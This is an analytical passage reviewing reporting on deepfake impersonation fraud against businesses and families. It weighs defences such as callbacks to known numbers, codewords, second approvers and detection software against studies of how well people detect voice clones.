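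### Deepfakes for sale

O'Flaherty reports Gartner's claim that "deepfake-as-a-service" is making attacks more frequent and easier for unskilled criminals. Criminals can buy such tools. For 404 Media's *'HELLO BOSS'*, reporters obtained Haotian AI, real-time face-swapping software marketed to scammers. They used it with a gaming laptop to put one reporter's face on another person in a Microsoft Teams call. Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* reports that Haotian AI and a similar company rent out their software for $1,000 to $10,000, and that a fake image costs $10 to $50.

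The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) examined 17 face-swapping tools and found that many were still imperfect, though some could already impersonate people convincingly in real time. A criminal who pays for a service may therefore get a much better fake than Greig made with free software.

It is harder to show that these sales have made attacks on companies more frequent. Group-IB collected just over 300 posts advertising such tools between 2022 and September 2025, or about seven a month. Its search terms included "KYC" ("know your customer"), the identity checks that banks run on new clients, so many sellers were probably helping buyers open accounts under false names. NordStellar's *How Deepfakes Fuel the Cybercrime Economy* (2026) found that dark-web discussion of deepfake fraud in the first five months of 2026 was already 39% above the total for all of 2025. That suggests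 fast-growing interest but doesn't show that attacks increased, and NordStellar sells dark-web monitoring.

Police agencies support the claim about skill. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026) says that accessible AI tools let cybercriminals "lower the barrier to entry". But Europol was writing about AI in general, not just fake voices.

### Smaller firms as targets

Cooper told O'Flaherty that criminals are turning to smaller companies, but the article has no figures for this. Of the article's two surveys, the one by Ironscales excluded companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, and Gartner's release does not break down the results by company size. TechRadar's *Watch out* nevertheless used the Gartner survey for a headline about deepfake attacks on "even small businesses".

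The UK government's survey compares firms by size, but only for all cyberattacks together. It found that 42% of the smallest businesses and 46% of small ones had noticed a breach or attack, compared with 65% of medium-sized and 69% of large ones. The same pattern appeared in earlier years. This doesn't refute Cooper, because large firms have more people to target and more staff who look for attacks. If every employee had a one in 5,000 chance of getting a fake call in a year, a firm of 50 would have a 1% chance of at least one call and a firm of 5,000 would have a 63% chance, even though criminals were equally interested in both.

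Cooper's prediction makes economic sense, since cheap tools make smaller thefts worthwhile. But small firms have an advantage against this kind of fraud, because an employee in an office of ten people can often walk across the room and ask whether a request is real.

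## The advice on checking a caller's identity

O'Flaherty's articles recommend ten main defences against someone posing as a colleague, nearly all of which come from the experts she quotes. Most appear in her 2025 feature for SC Media UK or her early 2026 feature for IT Pro. Yamout's and Sherrets's advice comes from IT Pro's 2023 article on AI threats. The table lists the defences roughly in the order they would be used.

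| Defence | Who recommended it to O'Flaherty |
|---|---|
| Less public audio and video of executives | Alexia Konstantinidi, Luke Cooper |
| Staff training | Dane Sherrets, Apeksha Kaushik, Ruth Wandhöfer, Konstantinidi |
| Detection software | Kaushik, Cooper |
| Permission to challenge superiors | Will Richmond-Coggan |
| Codewords for sensitive requests | Richmond-Coggan |
| Callback to a number already known | Camden Woollven, Cooper |
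| Confirmation through another channel | Michael Tigges, Woollven, and Cooper, who wants the channel set up in advance |
| Multi-factor authentication (MFA) | Maher Yamout, Kaushik |
| Two people to approve each payment | Woollven |
| A rehearsed response, including recalling the payment | Woollven |

MFA protects accounts by requiring two or more kinds of proof before granting access. Unlike the other measures, it does not test whether a request is genuine. O'Flaherty blurs this distinction in IT Pro, where she recommends MFA "for sensitive requests" and then quotes Cooper's advice to ring the finance chief back. Cooper is describing out-of-band verification, which means confirming a request through a different channel from the one it arrived on. A company that only switched on MFA for its email would have no protection from a fake video call.

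### A request for £400,000

Suppose a scammer uses live deepfakes of a finance director's face and voice on a video call with a finance employee. The scammer says the company will lose a deal unless the employee sends £400,000 to a new supplier within the hour.

The first three defences do little by this point. The company may have taken down most of its executives' videos, but one remaining podcast is enough to make a clone. The employee's training may have covered badly synced lips, which this fake doesn't have. The detection software may not flag the call, and the employee may then trust the caller more than they would have without the software.

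Richmond-Coggan told O'Flaherty that leaders should let employees verify a request, even in an emergency. But if an employee has seen a manager lose their temper over this kind of delay, an impostor can get them to skip the check just by sounding annoyed.

When the employee asks for the codeword, an impostor might claim to have forgotten it, and a nervous employee might accept the excuse. Worse, the employee might say the word first ("Is it still Bluebird?"), and the criminal could then use it on a colleague. The person making the request should have to say the codeword, and the company should change it after any suspicious call.

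Next, the employee hangs up and rings the director's mobile, using the number in the company's own directory. This is the best single check, but if the number comes from the meeting invitation, the criminal will answer. Waiting for the "director" to ring back is no substitute because, as the security training company SANS warns, criminals can easily fake caller ID. Faking it changes the number shown on an incoming call but doesn't divert a call the employee makes. Probably the most common problem is that the real director doesn't pick up, in which case the payment has to wait, even if the hour runs out.

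The employee could also message the director on Slack or Teams, but this check fails if the criminal controls the director's account. If the employee goes ahead with the payment, they enter a password and a code from their phone on the bank's website. This multi-factor authentication (MFA) stops criminals from logging in as the employee, but it doesn't stop a payment that the real employee makes.

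A colleague must then release the money. This fails if the colleague takes the employee's word that the director approved it, or was on the same fake call, so the colleague should make their own callback.

If a company has already sent the money, it must immediately ask its bank to recall it. Woollven recommends practising this so that staff know who to ring. Alex Hinchliffe of Unit 42 told O'Flaherty in ITPro's *What is business email compromise (BEC)?* that criminals can move stolen money on immediately. A recall plan would have helped Arup much less because it discovered the fraud late.

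Woollven also said that if something feels urgent, "it's probably fake". That is a poor rule for a finance department, which gets plenty of genuine urgent requests, and it would miss a fraud that doesn't rush the victim, like the one at Arup. Requiring a callback for every large payment to a new account would be safer, whether or not the request seems urgent.

### Which checks would have stopped the reported frauds

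A callback before the first payment would probably have protected the British energy company. A call to the director on a known number would also have exposed the $35 million fraud. A second approver might not have caught it, because the forged letter and emails could have convinced that person just as easily.

At Arup, even a weak check, such as asking for a codeword or posing a question, could have exposed the fraud, because the finance chief on the call was pre-recorded and could not have answered. Calling the UK head office would have been more reliable, since the fraudsters could have blamed a missing answer on a bad connection.

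Payment controls would not have prevented the attack in Kroll's case, where a cloned voice note led an employee to download malware. The employee needed to call the executive about the file, and the company could have blocked unapproved downloads. KnowBe4 had no trusted number to call for an applicant it had never met. It could have called the referees and released the laptop only to someone whose face matched their identity document.

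O'Flaherty's article on business email compromise gives an example of a check that worked. David Warshavski of the security firm Sygnia described criminals who faked a chief executive's voice with a public voice generator and sent the recording to the finance chief from an unknown number. The voice was very close to the original, but the finance chief "immediately reached out" to the chief executive and stopped the fraud without any special technology.

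### Why the channel should be chosen in advance

Tigges told O'Flaherty that an employee who gets a request in a Zoom meeting should send the person a Slack message. This is good advice if the employee starts the new conversation, but "use another channel" is easy to misread. In the paired attacks that Konstantinidi described, the same criminal sends the cloned voice message and the email, so an employee should not treat the email as confirmation.

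Work platforms don't solve this. In *Multi-channel phishing attacks* (ITPro, 2026), O'Flaherty reported that KnowBe4 had recorded a 41% increase in attacks through Microsoft Teams between October 2025 and March 2026. The figure covers phishing in general, so it is weak evidence about deepfakes. Ray Canzanese of the security company Netskope told O'Flaherty that criminals also use Zoom and fake meeting invitations, because employees trust these tools.

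Huntress, Tigges's employer, investigated an attack in which the attackers moved their victim between different services, all of which they had chosen. According to The Hacker News, someone contacted an employee of a cryptocurrency foundation on Telegram and sent a link to book a Google Meet call, but the link led to a fake Zoom site. Weeks later, the employee joined a group meeting there with several deepfakes of the company's leaders.

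A channel agreed in advance is safer because the person making the request doesn't choose it. The employee looks up the contact details in a record that an outsider can't edit, then starts the conversation. A criminal could fake the reply only by taking over that phone or account before the employee used it.

Criminals can sometimes take over the account an employee would use to check a request. Stephanie Carruthers, who runs mock attacks for IBM, told Kosinski in *Scam (increasingly) likely* that her team phones clients' help desks, poses as an employee and asks for a password reset, and that this had worked every time. A criminal who got into an executive's Teams account this way could confirm their own request. Luiz Simpson of the security consultancy Bridewell described another method to O'Flaherty, in which users who have already logged in grant a malicious app access to their data,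 so the attacker doesn't have to get past multi-factor authentication.

Simpson recommends passkeys, login credentials that work only on the genuine website and so can't be typed into a fake one. They improve on passwords but don't help if the help desk registers a new passkey for an impostor, so help desks need callbacks as much as finance departments do. For a sum like £400,000, a phone call is also a better check than a chat message, because the criminal would have to control the director's phone and imitate their voice throughout the call.

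### The personal question at Ferrari

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that a Ferrari executive had received WhatsApp messages and then a call from someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The caller imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent and talked about a confidential deal. The executive became suspicious and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

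The Ferrari executive's question worked where a codeword might have failed, because nobody had written the answer in a security policy or shared it with a whole department. But it depended on a recent private conversation, and the executive had to be suspicious enough to ask. An accounts clerk who has never met the chief executive has no such question to ask, and criminals who have read an executive's email may know the answer. A callback is still needed when the caller answers correctly, though a wrong answer is a good reason to end the call.

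Jon Renshaw of the security company NCC Group recommended asking personal questions in ITPro's *Preventing deepfake attacks*, which O'Flaherty did not write. He also suggested asking a video caller to move around or change filters, since deepfake software does this poorly. The video test will become outdated sooner, because better software makes a moving face easier to fake but doesn't give a criminal the answers to personal questions, such as which book Vigna recommended. A deepfake researcher predicted in Fortune's *2026 deepfakes outlook forecast* (2025) that fakes would become able to react to people in real time.

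### Whether people can hear a clone

Recent experiments suggest employees should not rely on recognizing a caller's voice. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned 220 people's voices with a commercial service and played pairs of clips to 304 listeners. When a pair contained a clone and the real speaker, listeners judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. They rarely made that judgment about two different people with similar voices, so they weren't just calling every pair the same.

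Another 300 listeners heard single clips and had to say whether each voice was real. They identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, when guessing would give 50%. An employee with those success rates who took 1,000 work calls, one of them fake, would wrongly suspect about 325 real colleagues and have a 39% chance of missing the fake. The average clip lasted only about five seconds, and listeners did better with longer ones, so a clone may be easier to detect in a long conversation.

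In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), listeners judged voice clones to be human almost as often as real voices. Fifty listeners called 58% of the clones human, compared with 62% of the real recordings. In a second experiment with 50 people, the figures were 70% and 72%. However, the researchers had removed breaths and stumbles from all the recordings, which may have made the real people sound less human.

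The largest and newest of these studies, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), collected judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. When a clone followed a real recording of the same person, 59% of responses were "same speaker". For two real recordings of one person, the figure was 69%, so the clones did nearly as well as the genuine voices. The 59% is well below Barrington's 80%, but the two studies used different software and recordings, so the difference doesn't mean that clones have got worse.

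An employee usually knows the boss's voice, which should help, but may also be on a bad line and thinking about the payment. None of the three studies tested a clone of a familiar colleague's voice under those conditions. Tang and Groh's listeners failed to identify the speaker in 78% of trials, and the listeners in Barrington's and Lavan's studies heard strangers' voices.

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, did use scam scripts. Their 22 participants heard 16 short clips and were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. The exact figure deserves little weight, because the study used just two human speakers and two generic AI voices, neither of them a clone. The more useful finding is that participants were often fairly confident when they were wrong.

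### Detection software

O'Flaherty's articles have become more positive about detection tools. In 2023, she reported the view of Kevin Curran, a cybersecurity professor at Ulster University, that no known tools could identify attacks made with generative AI. That was too broad a claim about deepfakes, since Intel had launched a video detector, FakeCatcher, in late 2022 and claimed 96% accuracy. Curran may also have had AI-written emails in mind. In 2025, Kaushik told O'Flaherty that many organisations were deploying real-time detection. By early 2026, Cooper was recommending tools that flag suspicious content for a person to review, while warning that they were "not foolproof".

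Cooper's view fits the evidence best. Chandra and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested detectors on 56.5 hours of audio and 45 hours of video that had circulated in 2024. On a standard measure of telling real from fake, open-source detectors scored 48% lower for audio and 50% lower for video than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but were still less accurate than human forensic analysts.

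Detectors learn from examples and struggle with new cloning methods, as RTÉ explains. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) also notes that people and detectors share some weaknesses, so software may miss some of the same fakes that convince the employee. Kaushik also mentioned digital watermarks, but these help only when the criminal's software adds them. A company can reasonably treat a detector's warning as a reason to call back, but should never skip the callback because the detector gave no warning.

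### What training can do

Nearly every article recommends staff training, but evidence from phishing emails is discouraging. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) reports an eight-month randomised trial of training, with ten simulated phishing campaigns and more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. The failure rates of trained and untrained staff differed by only 1.7 percentage points, and employees who had recently completed their annual security course did no better than others.

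Training people to hear fakes may be even harder. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, published in 2026, found that brief practice changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not help them tell real from fake. The neuroscientist Thea Mannix told John Leyden in SC Media UK that staff can learn fixed warning signs in an email, such as a mismatched reply address, but that calls have few equivalents.

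Companies would do better to train people to check requests. Hinchliffe told O'Flaherty that finance staff should learn to validate every transfer request through verified contacts. Ho's trial measured reactions to emails, so it doesn't show whether practising callbacks works. But callbacks have a clear advantage over spotting fakes, because an employee can make one even when completely convinced by the voice. Danny Jenkins of the security company ThreatLocker told O'Flaherty that no amount of training would prevent every phishing attempt, and that companies should limit the damage a mistake can do. For payments, that means keeping the second approver however well trained the first employee is.

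### Advice for families

Searches of Forbes, the Guardian and the Observer found no article by O'Flaherty about scams that imitate relatives. Official advice for families is similar to the advice for companies. In December 2024, the FBI told families to agree on a secret word or phrase to verify each other's identity. If a caller claims to be from a bank or the police, the UK's Friends Against Scams, a National Trading Standards campaign, advises hanging up, waiting a few minutes and ringing a number you found yourself, or dialling 159 to reach your bank.

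In *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, Arshad (2026) reported that a marketing professor similarly recommended a family safe word. A frightened parent may forget to ask for it, or may say it before the caller does. Ringing the child's phone, or someone likely to be with them, is therefore a better first step, and the safe word is most useful when nobody answers.
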